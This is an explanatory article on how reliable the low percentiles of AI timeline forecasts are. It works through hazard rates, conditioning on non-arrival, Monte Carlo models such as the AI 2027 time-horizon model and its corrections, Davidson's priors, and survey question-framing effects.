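# How reliable are the early tails of AI timeline forecasts?

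## What is the early tail of an AI timeline forecast?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Careful forecasters usually give a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each of many possible years, rather than a single date. The early tail of that distribution covers the soonest arrival dates, roughly the first 10% of the probability. Someone who expects AI to transform the world in the late 2030s may still give a 10% chance that it will happen in the next three years, and much of the argument about how urgently to prepare depends on that 10%.

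Researchers have collected such numbers for at least fifteen years. In 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, asked 35 people to name the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence. The median answers were 2028 for the 10% date and 2050 for the 50% date.

### A small example

Take an invented forecast for an invented milestone, made on 1 January 2027.

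| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of it, F(t) | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% | 4.0% |
| 2028 | 6% | 10% | 6.3% |
| 2029 | 8% | 18% | 8.9% |
| 2030 | 10% | 28% | 12.2% |
| 2031 | 12% | 40% | 16.7% |
| 2032 | 10% | 50% | 16.7% |
| 2033 | 8% | 58% | 16.0% |
| 2034 | 6% | 64% | 14.3% |
| 2035–2050 | 26% | 90% | |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | | |

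The third column is the running total of the second. If T is the unknown arrival date, F(t) is the probability that T falls on or before date t. Statisticians call F the cumulative distribution function, and its graph climbs from zero towards one.

Each percentile is the date by which F reaches that percentage. Here the 10th percentile is the end of 2028, the 50th percentile, or median, is the end of 2032, and the 90th is the end of 2050. The 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th. It extends four years before the median and eighteen years after it, and most published AI timelines are skewed in the same direction.

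The hazard rate in the last column is the chance that the milestone arrives in a given year if it has not arrived earlier. For 2029, the forecaster gives an 8% chance that it arrives during the year and a 90% chance that it has not arrived before the year begins, so the hazard rate is 8/90, or 8.9%.

The mode is the single most likely year, 2031 in the table, and people often mistake it for the other numbers. In a lopsided distribution like this one, it comes before the median. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), described a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. That was their modal year, and their medians were somewhat later. Scott Alexander, one of the co-authors, called it something like an "80th percentile fast scenario" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He was counting from the slow end, so in the terms used above that is about the 20th percentile.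 Many readers still took 2027 for a confident prediction. When the team released a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers compared the old mode with a figure closer to a new median and reported the difference as a delay. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* tried to correct this mistake. With the invented forecast, the same mistake would produce an apparent delay of more than a year, even though the forecast had not changed.

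### What happens when nothing arrives

Suppose it is now January 2029 and the milestone has not arrived. The forecaster can cross out the first two rows, but the remaining probabilities add up to only 90% and have to be scaled up to fill the gap. For a present date s and a later date t the rule is:

P(T ≤ t | T > s) = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

The chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is now (0.28 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), which is 20%. The numerator is the probability that the forecast placed between the two dates, and the denominator is all the probability that remains.

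In January 2027 this forecaster gave a 10% chance to the next two years, and in January 2029 gives a 20% chance to the next two years. The chance doubled because the hazard rate rises over time, not because the forecaster learned anything alarming. The only new information is that nothing happened. With a constant hazard rate of 5% a year, the two-year chance would stay at 9.75%, and with a falling hazard rate it would shrink.

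The percentiles move too. The new 10th percentile is the date at which the old curve reaches 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90, or 19%, which falls in early February 2030 if the year's probability is evenly spread. The new median is the date at which the old curve reaches 55%, in August 2033. So two uneventful years make the 10th percentile thirteen months later and the median less than eight months later. The original forecast gave a 90% chance that 2027 and 2028 would be uneventful, so some of this movement is just arithmetic, even if a 10th percentile that keeps getting later may look like a forecaster avoiding refutation.

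The rule uses only the fact that the milestone has not happened. Over two years, a forecaster would also learn how fast AI had improved, and could move the forecast earlier or later as a result.

### A percentile of what?

A forecast of "10% by 2028" is unclear until the forecaster names the event. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists some of the events people mean when they discuss timelines: the development of a system with particular capabilities, an effect in the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, the moment humans drop out of AI research, a visible takeover by AI, and everyone's death. Years could separate the first of these from the last.

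Two descriptions of nearly the same event can produce 10% dates a decade apart. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023, most of whom were asked about one of two events. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour (FAOL) is the point at which machines can do the same for every occupation. Both questions asked about feasibility, regardless of adoption. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and the dates ought to be close. The medians were much further apart, at 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

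The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, uses narrower milestones. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the first milestone, the Automated Coder (AC), arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The second, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), arrives when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The third is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which matches or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work.

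AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines these phrases precisely enough to use in a model. An AC deployed today with 5% of a company's computing power would have to match the output of the company's human coders working without AI. A SAR must also qualify as an AC and, with 1% of the computing power, choose and interpret experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of researchers at the level of the company's best. A TED-AI, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States. This is a lower bar than HLMI in one respect, because HLMI also covers physical work.

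Members of the group gave these dates for AC in August 2026, in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

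Kokotajlo and Halstead give the same 10th percentile, but their 90th percentiles differ by almost twenty years. A low percentile alone is very weak evidence about the rest of the distribution.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to assuming that an AI that can do AI research would soon produce one that can do everything else. Tadepalli notes that people with long timelines often accept that AI research may be automated soon but doubt what follows, because progress in other fields may depend on data that is slow to collect. For them, evidence that SAR is near fattens the early tail for SAR but barely changes the one for TED-AI.

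### As fast as technically feasible

Many forecasts are also conditional. Respondents in 2011 had to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption" when asking about HLMI, but not when asking about FAOL.

The AI Futures Project uses a stronger condition. Since August 2026, its forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, for example with no government slowing it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters admit that they had been unclear about this. Their supporting documents had implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns, while some of the forecasters were explicitly assuming there would be none.

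A reader who wants the actual probability of early arrival has to adjust a full-speed forecast for the chance of a deliberate slowdown. If a forecaster gives 10% to arrival within two years at full speed, and the reader sees a 30% chance of a slowdown strong enough to rule that out, the reader's own estimate is 0.7 × 10%, or 7%. As long as a slowdown delays arrival, this adjustment can only lower the early tail or leave it unchanged. The full-speed number isn't wrong, and it may be more useful than the adjusted one to a government deciding whether to intervene.

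### Two published distributions

The philosopher Toby Ord published a personal forecast for transformative AI in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* in 2026. Ord loosely defines transformative AI as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned, meaning its aims conflicted with human ones. Ord's median arrival date is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years away and about a one in five chance of arrival within five years.

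Those numbers give a rough hazard rate. It averages about 3.5% a year over the first three years and a little under 6% over the next two, stays near 6.5% until 2038, and then drops below 2% for a long time afterwards. If three years pass without transformative AI, the conditioning rule gives a chance of (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 11%, that it arrives in the next two. So the risk in Ord's early tail is modest and rises slowly, and no particular year stands out.

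Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026, which Ord reproduces, is for TED-AI. Its mode is 2028, with a 27% chance of TED-AI by then. The 10th percentile is 2027, the median is 2030, and the 90th percentile is beyond 2050. Forethought also gives the figures by American presidential term: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later. If the current term ends without TED-AI, the next term's share rises from 35% to 49% (35/72), and the share for everything beyond the following two terms rises from 24% to 33%.

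Ord says a sensible policymaker would interpret Kokotajlo's curve as "no idea when it will happen". Ord concedes that this slightly understates the information in the curve, but it is a better summary than "four years", which is only the median. The two forecasts' 10th percentiles are about two years apart and their medians eight, but the forecasts are for different milestones, so disagreement about the speed of AI progress doesn't explain all of the difference.

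Ord's early tail is a considered personal judgement, while Kokotajlo's comes from a model that he adjusted by hand. In the post that introduced the AI Futures Project's new model at the end of December 2025, Kokotajlo kept the median but widened the distribution in both directions, putting about 9% on "things going crazy" by the end of 2026.

### Why the low percentiles matter, and how they fail

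People who warn that AI could transform the world within a few years often do not think it will. Their argument, which Forethought sums up as "big if true", is that a modest probability of something enormous can be a reason to start preparing now if preparation would take years. Ord compares people who ignore such a probability to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The AI Futures Project likewise writes that superintelligence "might be built soon, and thus we should be prepared", while denying that it can confidently name a year. Whether a probability is high enough to justify preparing now is a question about decisions, but answering it requires an estimate of that probability, which comes from the early tail of the forecast.

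An early tail is too fat if it holds more probability than the evidence supports, say 10% where 2% would be right. People then abandon slow projects that would have had time to succeed, and those who gave the warning lose credibility when the date passes. An early tail is too thin if it holds less probability than the evidence supports, say 2% where 10% would be right. An early arrival then surprises people who had been told, in effect, not to worry yet. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe what looks like a case of this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They estimated that AI was speeding up AI progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, when even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts from August had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then.

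Forecasters can disagree about which error people are making. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt put the chance at around 6%, so Anthropic's prediction fell in the early tail of his forecast. The outcome alone would not settle which of them had judged the evidence better, since events with a 6% chance sometimes happen.

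An early tail can also be too thin for different reasons. If the whole distribution is too late, correcting it means moving everything earlier, including the median. If the median is right but the spread is too narrow, correcting it means widening the distribution, which adds probability to the distant future as well as to next year. Kokotajlo widened his distribution in December 2025. Someone who sees only the 10th percentile cannot tell which correction a forecast needs.

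## How do forecasting models produce their low percentiles?

Forecasters who build a timeline model usually get its 10th percentile from a Monte Carlo simulation. They write a formula that turns a set of inputs into an arrival date, give each input a range instead of a single value, and have a computer run the formula thousands of times, drawing the inputs at random from those ranges. With 10,000 runs, the 10th percentile is roughly the thousandth-earliest arrival date.

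Those thousand dates come from runs in which the random draws happened to produce fast progress. They can't come directly from data, because nobody has observed an early arrival. How early these runs finish depends on how fast the forecaster allowed each input to be and on how the formula combines several fast inputs.

### A simulation, step by step

The model behind *AI 2027* is useful to examine because its code is public and others have criticized it in detail. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading AI company can do, thirty times as fast, and cheaply enough for the company to run thirty copies per human engineer. This is a somewhat higher bar than AC.

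They built two models. The simpler one extrapolates the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had found that this length was doubling every few months. Lifland's inputs were these:

| Input | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in March 2025, at 80% success | 15 minutes | none, a fixed value |
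| Time the horizon takes to double | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Horizon that a superhuman coder needs | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Lead of internal AI models over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

The horizons are in working time, at 2,000 hours a year. Lifland thought an AI able to do six-month tasks in a real job would be enough. He raised the requirement to ten years for METR's tasks because they are tidier than real work and the people METR timed were not top experts working on familiar code. Jurkovic put the median requirement at only a month and a half. The doubling time is a compromise between METR's long-run figure of 7 months and a post-2024 figure of 3.5 months that rests on few data points.

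The ranges are lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the input follows a bell curve.

The model draws the shape of the growth curve last. Lifland gave 45% probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to growth that slows down. Jurkovic's weights were 50%, 40% and 10%.

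In each run, the computer draws a value for each uncertain input and calculates when the horizon reaches the required length. It adds the delay for speed and cost and subtracts the internal lead. Then it shortens the result because AI assistance should speed up AI research in the meantime.

A run with every input at its median goes from 15 minutes to 20,000 hours, which is an 80,000-fold increase, or 16.3 doublings. At 4.5 months each, the doublings take 73 months and end in April 2031, and the two adjustments move the date to about July 2031. With the research speed-ups included, the model gives September 2028 for this run, according to results the AI Futures Project published later. With superexponential growth and everything else unchanged, it gives January 2027.

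### A curve that reaches infinity

If the first doubling takes T0 months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

T0 × (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α

months in total. As n grows, (1 − α)^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T0/α. With T0 = 4.5 and α = 0.1, that limit is 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. Neither the starting horizon nor the required horizon appears in T0/α.

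The table gives the months needed at the median doubling time, before any speed-ups or other adjustments.

| From | To | Doublings | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 250 hours (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 20,000 hours (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 20,000 hours | 52 | 234 | 45 |
| Any horizon | Infinity | No limit | Never | 45 |

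Jurkovic and Lifland's estimates of the required horizon differed by a factor of eighty. That difference changes the forecast date by 28 months on the exponential branch and by less than eight months on the superexponential one.

The early tail comes from draws with short doubling times. At the 10th percentile, the doubling time is 2.5 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 25 months, in April 2027. One draw in ten is at least this fast. If the superexponential branch has a weight of 40%, it alone contributes 0.4 × 10%, or 4%, to the probability of an infinite horizon by April 2027. With Lifland's weight of 45%, it contributes 4.5%.

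The calculation assumes that the computer draws the doubling time and the growth curve independently, and that α is exactly 0.1, as it was in the original code. It leaves out the research speed-ups, which would raise the figure, and the delay for speed and cost, which would lower the chance of an actual superhuman coder by that date.

The model doesn't require an infinite horizon for a superhuman coder. If a horizon of ten years is enough, the superexponential branch reaches it within the 25 months for any doubling time below about three months. About 19% of the draws from Lifland's range are that fast, so this branch adds about 8.5 percentage points to the chance of crossing the threshold early. The exponential branch has the same weight but needs a doubling time of about a month and a half, so it adds only about 0.5 points. Letting the required horizon vary over its whole range raises the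 two contributions to roughly 10 and 2.5 points. About four fifths of the chance of crossing early therefore comes from the superexponential branch, whose weight the forecasters chose by judgement.

The full simulation also includes the speed-ups and the internal lead. With Lifland's inputs, its 10th percentile was October 2025, six months after publication.

### Starting from fifteen nanoseconds

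One reader reran the code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. An AI with that horizon could do nothing useful. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026. The 36 extra doublings add more than thirteen years on the exponential branch but eight months on the superexponential branch.

One commenter thought it unreasonable for a model to give a 10% chance of a superhuman coder within a year if current AI had a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds, but could accept this if the model simply wasn't very good at 10th and 90th percentiles. In that case, though, its 10th percentile would be of little use to forecast readers. Lifland at first defended getting similar 10th percentiles from very different starting points, because superexponential growth was possible in all of them, but later agreed that the behaviour was wrong for very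 low starting points.

On reflection, he answered that nobody should change the starting horizon without adjusting other parameters. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, an AI with a tiny horizon should also have a much longer doubling time, which shifts the curve to the right. The forecast's write-up now adds that the probability of superexponential growth should fall too. These adjustments resolve the problem with nanosecond starting horizons, which were never a realistic input. But the curve's parameters then have to be right for the present horizon in particular, and α was a guess. Halving α from 0.1 to 0.05 delays the point at which the horizon becomes infinite from 45 months away to 90.

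In June 2025 a computational physicist published a critique of the model that focused on this curve. He objected that the model gave α no uncertainty range, although few inputs mattered more, and that there was little justification for choosing this curve. To show how little the data constrained the forecast, he fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's measurements. Both fitted closely, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of only a few months by then.

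Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that they should have put more than 45% on superexponential growth. They argued that an AI better than people at every coding task would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, which an exponential curve never reaches. They also argued that long tasks depend heavily on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so progress on one long task carries over to others more than progress on short tasks does. The physicist doubted both arguments. He thought it made little sense for horizons to become infinite, and he expected long tasks to be harder for AI to learn because there are fewer examples to train on.

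The early tail depends on when the curve bends upwards and how sharply, even if the forecasters are right that it must eventually bend. Lifland tried to check both by estimating how hard various doublings are relative to each other, without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. He expected the bend to come between horizons of weeks and months. By that standard, the published curve was too aggressive at short horizons.

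### What the corrections changed

The physicist had also noticed that the model gave an implausible result when run backwards. It implied that AI research was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup from AI was 3% to 30%.

The cause was a bug in how the code interpolated AI's speedup of research between today and the arrival of a superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic meant to interpolate only the part of the multiplier above 1, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier. If the speedup is 1.1-fold today and 8.5-fold when a superhuman coder arrives, the intended method gives 1.87 at the halfway point, while the code gave 3.06. Fixing the bug moved the median about nine months later.

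Lifland had already made other changes after criticism from a second reader, Peter Johnson. The biggest was to account better for diminishing returns, which make each further improvement in software take more research than the last. Lifland also replaced the fixed chance of superexponential growth with one that starts at 25% and rises as the horizon grows. With 25% in place of 40%, the 4% calculated above becomes 2.5%. All the corrections together moved his median in this model from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

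The changes made before the bug fix moved the 10th percentile only six months later, from October 2025 to April 2026. They moved the median 18 months later, to February 2029, and the 90th percentile thirteen years later, to 2052. A likely reason is that most of the changes weakened the feedback from AI to AI research, which needs time to build up, and the fastest runs finish before it matters much. So a modeller can correct serious mistakes and see little change in the first 10% of the distribution.

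The forecasters paid each critic $500 and regarded errors of this size as normal in a young field. They pointed out that a 30% chance by the end of 2027 is still high. That's fair, but a reader in April 2025 could not have known that fixing errors would lower the 55% estimate by 25 percentage points.

### Inputs that are fast together

Lifland preferred the other model by him and Jurkovic, called benchmarks and gaps. It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. It then adds the months needed to cross a series of gaps between that benchmark and real work.

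A fitted curve put the RE-Bench date in 2026, but the simulation did not use the fit directly. Each forecaster supplied a range by judgement, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The first gap is a further increase in the time horizon. Lifland estimated the other six as follows, in months of progress at the 2024 pace:

| Gap | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Large codebases | 0.5 | 3 |
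| Working without outside feedback | 0.8 | 6 |
| Several interacting projects | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Speed and cost | 1 | 6.9 |
| Anything else | 1 | 5.5 |

The medians of the six gaps add up to 24.5 months, and the 10th percentiles add up to 4.3 months. A run is more likely to come near 4.3 months if the gaps vary together. If the draws were independent, a slow gap would nearly always offset a quick one, and the chance of all six gaps being at or below their 10th percentiles would be 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

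Lifland and Jurkovic reasoned that if one of these abilities turns out to be easy, the others probably will too, so they drew the gaps from linked bell curves with a correlation of 0.7 instead of treating them as independent. For six gaps, this raises the chance that all are at or below their 10th percentiles to about 1.4%. The chance that all six are at or above their 90th percentiles rises by the same amount, so correlation also fattens the late tail.

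Some correlation seems right, because the same underlying progress would help close several gaps. But nobody has measured the correlation for abilities that AI doesn't have yet. Two forecasters could agree on every line of the table and still get quite different 10th percentiles because they assumed different correlations.

Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch used the same structure with their own estimates. They thought most of the gaps were wider. Their combined median was 2032, compared with 2027 for Jurkovic, and their 10th percentile was 2026, compared with 2025 for his.

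### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both models with one based on effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted for improvements in software. If a new method gets the same result with half the computing power, effective compute doubles.

The model calculates a feedback loop in which researchers and computing power for experiments produce better software, which raises effective compute. More effective compute makes AI better at research, which adds to the supply of research labour. The model has three stages. The first lasts until AC arrives. The second lasts until SAR, and its length depends on how fast AI acquires research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers. The model also slows the growth of computing power and staff in later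 years, which the old models allowed for only crudely.

For AC, the December version still relied on METR's time horizons, but it extrapolated them against effective compute instead of calendar time. It also kept a version of α, which the modellers call the doubling difficulty growth factor. This is the difficulty of each doubling divided by that of the one before. A value of 0.9 corresponds to the old α of 0.1, and a value of 1 gives exponential growth. Lifland's new median was 0.92.

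In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), the researcher Thomas Kwa counts 33 parameters in this model and calculates that the growth factor alone could move AC from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined to estimate the factor precisely. Kokotajlo tried a pure exponential trend with his own settings and got 2034, five years later than with his preferred curve. With the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, the exponential trend gave 2030.

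Correlated inputs also affect the low percentiles, especially for milestones after AC. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, runs with fast progress in coding tend to have fast progress in research taste. AI feeds back into research at least as strongly as the project's older model assumed in 17% of all runs, but in 35% of the runs with a superhuman coder in 2027. A model that sampled the two rates of progress independently would have fewer runs in which superintelligence quickly follows an early AC.

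The old time-horizon model's median date for a superhuman coder became roughly the 9th percentile in the same forecaster's new model eight months later. The modellers attribute more of the change to better modelling than to new evidence.

After running the simulation, Lifland moved its median for AC from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found and for shortages of training data. His final 10th percentile was mid-2027, and his 90th percentile moved from 2062 to 2085. He had made a similar adjustment in April 2025, when the models gave medians of 2027 and 2028 and he published 2030.

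### A model with hard limits

Kwa wanted something easier to understand, and built a model with eight parameters in about fifteen hours. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, C computing power, L human research labour and f the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. Software improves at the rate

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

and the automated fraction is

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

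Here α (a different α from the one above) measures how much extra labour helps, ζ does the same for computing power, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is the steepness of the rise. People work only on what AI can't do, so when f is one half, they concentrate on half the tasks, which in effect doubles research labour.

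The median date for 99% automation is 2032. Kwa deliberately left out superexponential growth in capabilities, and f can approach 1 but never reach it. Automated tasks also can't substitute for the remaining human ones. So the model has no equivalent of the branch that produced most of the early tail in 2025.

His input ranges also limit the tails. Every draw comes from a triangular distribution, which has a lowest and a highest possible value. For example, 1/v is always between 1.5 and 4.2. In the *AI 2027* model, a fifth of the draws for an input fell outside the interval in the table, but here none do. Because the eight inputs are bounded, there is an earliest date the model can produce.

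Values near the limits of an input's range are rare, and combinations of such values are much rarer because METR's note treats the inputs as independent. In a symmetric triangular distribution, 2% of draws fall in the lowest tenth of the range, so two independent inputs both fall there in 0.04% of runs.

This also thins the late tail. Kwa estimates that dates after 2036 would require both slow automation, with 1/v above about 3.6, and steeply diminishing returns, with β above about 0.9. If the triangular distributions are symmetric, about 10% of draws meet the first condition, about 4% meet the second, and 0.4% meet both. Both could easily occur if AI research is harder than expected, but the model cannot represent that connection. Lifland thought the model was implausibly confident that 99% automation would come before 2040, and Kwa agreed that his own views were less certain than the model's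 output.

### Extrapolating the speed-up

In August 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead gave most of the weight in their forecasts to a different measure, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up coding at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1.

A simplified version needs only three numbers: the uplift today, u; the uplift that corresponds to AC, U; and the time D in which uplift minus 1 doubles. The time to AC is

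D × log2((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an AC uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings and takes about 21 months.

The figure of 2 lies between very different pieces of evidence. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 reported an average uplift of 4. According to these surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because the AI model in use at the end of the period was unusually far ahead of the trend. At that slower rate, AC is 2.66 doublings, or about 9 months, away from an uplift of 4.

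At the other extreme, a METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this was probably too low, since people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. With a starting uplift of 1.04 and Kokotajlo's doubling time, AC is almost nine doublings away, or 44 months.

The early end of this range depends on how far to trust AI company employees' reports of how much AI helps them. If they exaggerate by a constant proportion, the starting level is too high but the doubling time is still right. If they exaggerate more as enthusiasm grows, both inputs are too optimistic. The wait is about 13 months with only the higher starting level, about 15 with only the shorter doubling time, and 9 with both. The early tail therefore again depends on whether the inputs are wrong together.

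The threshold matters less than it did for time horizons. Raising the AC uplift from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months. The full model also lets the doubling time shorten as AC approaches, but this affects the forecast much less than the old α did. Uplift is in this respect a better quantity to extrapolate, though it is much harder to measure.

The forecasters kept the version based on time horizons and added one based on revenue. They related the leading AI company's annual revenue to a general score of AI capability, and guessed how much revenue a company would have when it had just reached AC. Revenue had risen tenfold for every 15-point increase in the score. They assumed revenue growth would slow from Anthropic's tenfold a year, because it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

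Each forecaster then takes a weighted average of the three versions. If F1, F2 and F3 are the probabilities of arrival by some date, the combined probability is w1F1 + w2F2 + w3F3. For an early date, nearly all of this probability can come from the fastest version. Suppose one version with a weight of 30% gives a one-in-three chance of AC by a certain date, and the other two give no chance. The combined chance is 10%, so that date is the 10th percentile.

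With Kokotajlo's settings, all three versions gave nearly the same answer, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the versions had less in common, but the same person chose the inputs for all of them. The forecasters also acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. Halstead, by contrast, lowered his model's 70% probability of AC by January 2030 to 60% because it felt too confident to him.

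### A tail from a hazard rate

A forecasting model can produce an early tail without extrapolating AI progress. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked when someone should expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that it had not yet produced AGI. AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human.

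The method treats each year of research as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. Before the first trial, the forecaster thinks the chance is 1/N. After n failures, the estimated chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (N + n/v)

where v sets how quickly failures lower the estimate. (It is unrelated to Kwa's v.) This is a hazard rate.

Davidson's central choice was N = 300 and v = 1. He based the first number on loose comparisons with other ambitious research programmes and other technologies that transformed work. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years of failure, so the hazard rate for 2021 was 1/364, or about 0.27%. If that year failed too, the next rate was 1/365, and so on. The chance of sixteen more failures, up to the end of 2036, is

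363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

because all the numbers in between cancel. That is 95.8%, which leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. The same formula gives 0.8% for the first three years and a 10th percentile around 2061.

The 64 failures lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, so the tail comes almost entirely from the initial guess about how hard AGI is. Setting N = 2, the traditional choice for someone who knows nothing, gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, but it also implies that researchers in 1956 had an even chance of succeeding in their first year.

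Besides years, Davidson also counted percentage increases in total research effort and in the computing power used for the largest AI systems as trials. Both were growing quickly, so each future year contained more trials, and the central estimates for 2036 rose to 8% using research effort and 15% using computing power. A weighted combination of the approaches, with some weight on AGI being impossible, gave 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

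Davidson warned that the method's near-term probabilities were too high because it ignored how far the AI systems of 2021 were from AGI. The method also ignores rapid progress. In the version that counts years, the hazard rate falls slightly with each year that passes without AGI, even if AI learns to do most of a programmer's job in that time.

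## How do surveys and forecasting panels produce theirs?

Surveys produce an early tail without a model of AI progress. Researchers ask people for a few points on their probability distributions, then combine thousands of these partial answers into one curve. How researchers ask the questions and combine the answers can move the 10% date by decades.

The largest example is the 2023 survey that Grace and colleagues ran for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. They invited researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 15% took part. Each respondent gave three points for a milestone, each pairing a date with the probability of reaching the milestone by then. The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, so many of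 the points were probably first impressions.

### Asking for a date or a probability

Half of the respondents saw three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and gave the number of years until the milestone would be that likely. The other half saw three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and gave the chance that the milestone would arrive within each. Both halves were describing the same kind of curve, so their answers should roughly agree. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the raw answers:

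| Milestone | What respondents gave | Median answer | Middle 70% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Years until a 10% chance | 5 years | 2 to 20 years |
| HLMI | Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% to 50% |
| FAOL | Years until a 10% chance | 40 years | 10 to 100 years |
| FAOL | Chance within 10 years | 0% | 0% to 10% |

People who gave dates put a 10% chance of HLMI at five years, while people who gave probabilities put it at ten. At twenty years, the median chance was 50% among those who gave dates and 30% among those who gave probabilities.

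The effect also appears outside HLMI, in forecasts for the job of retail salesperson. Respondents asked for a probability for 2043 gave a median of 50%, but about 85% of those asked for the 50% date chose 2043 or earlier. Grace and colleagues don't know which version of the question is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

One possible reason for the difference is that respondents who find early arrival absurd can answer 0% when asked for the probability of arrival by a given date. When asked for the date by which the probability reaches 10%, they have to name one, and they may give the earliest date they think is worth mentioning. That would make the early tail too fat in the date version. But respondents may also carelessly round 2% down to 0% for the next ten years, which would make the early tail too thin in the probability version.

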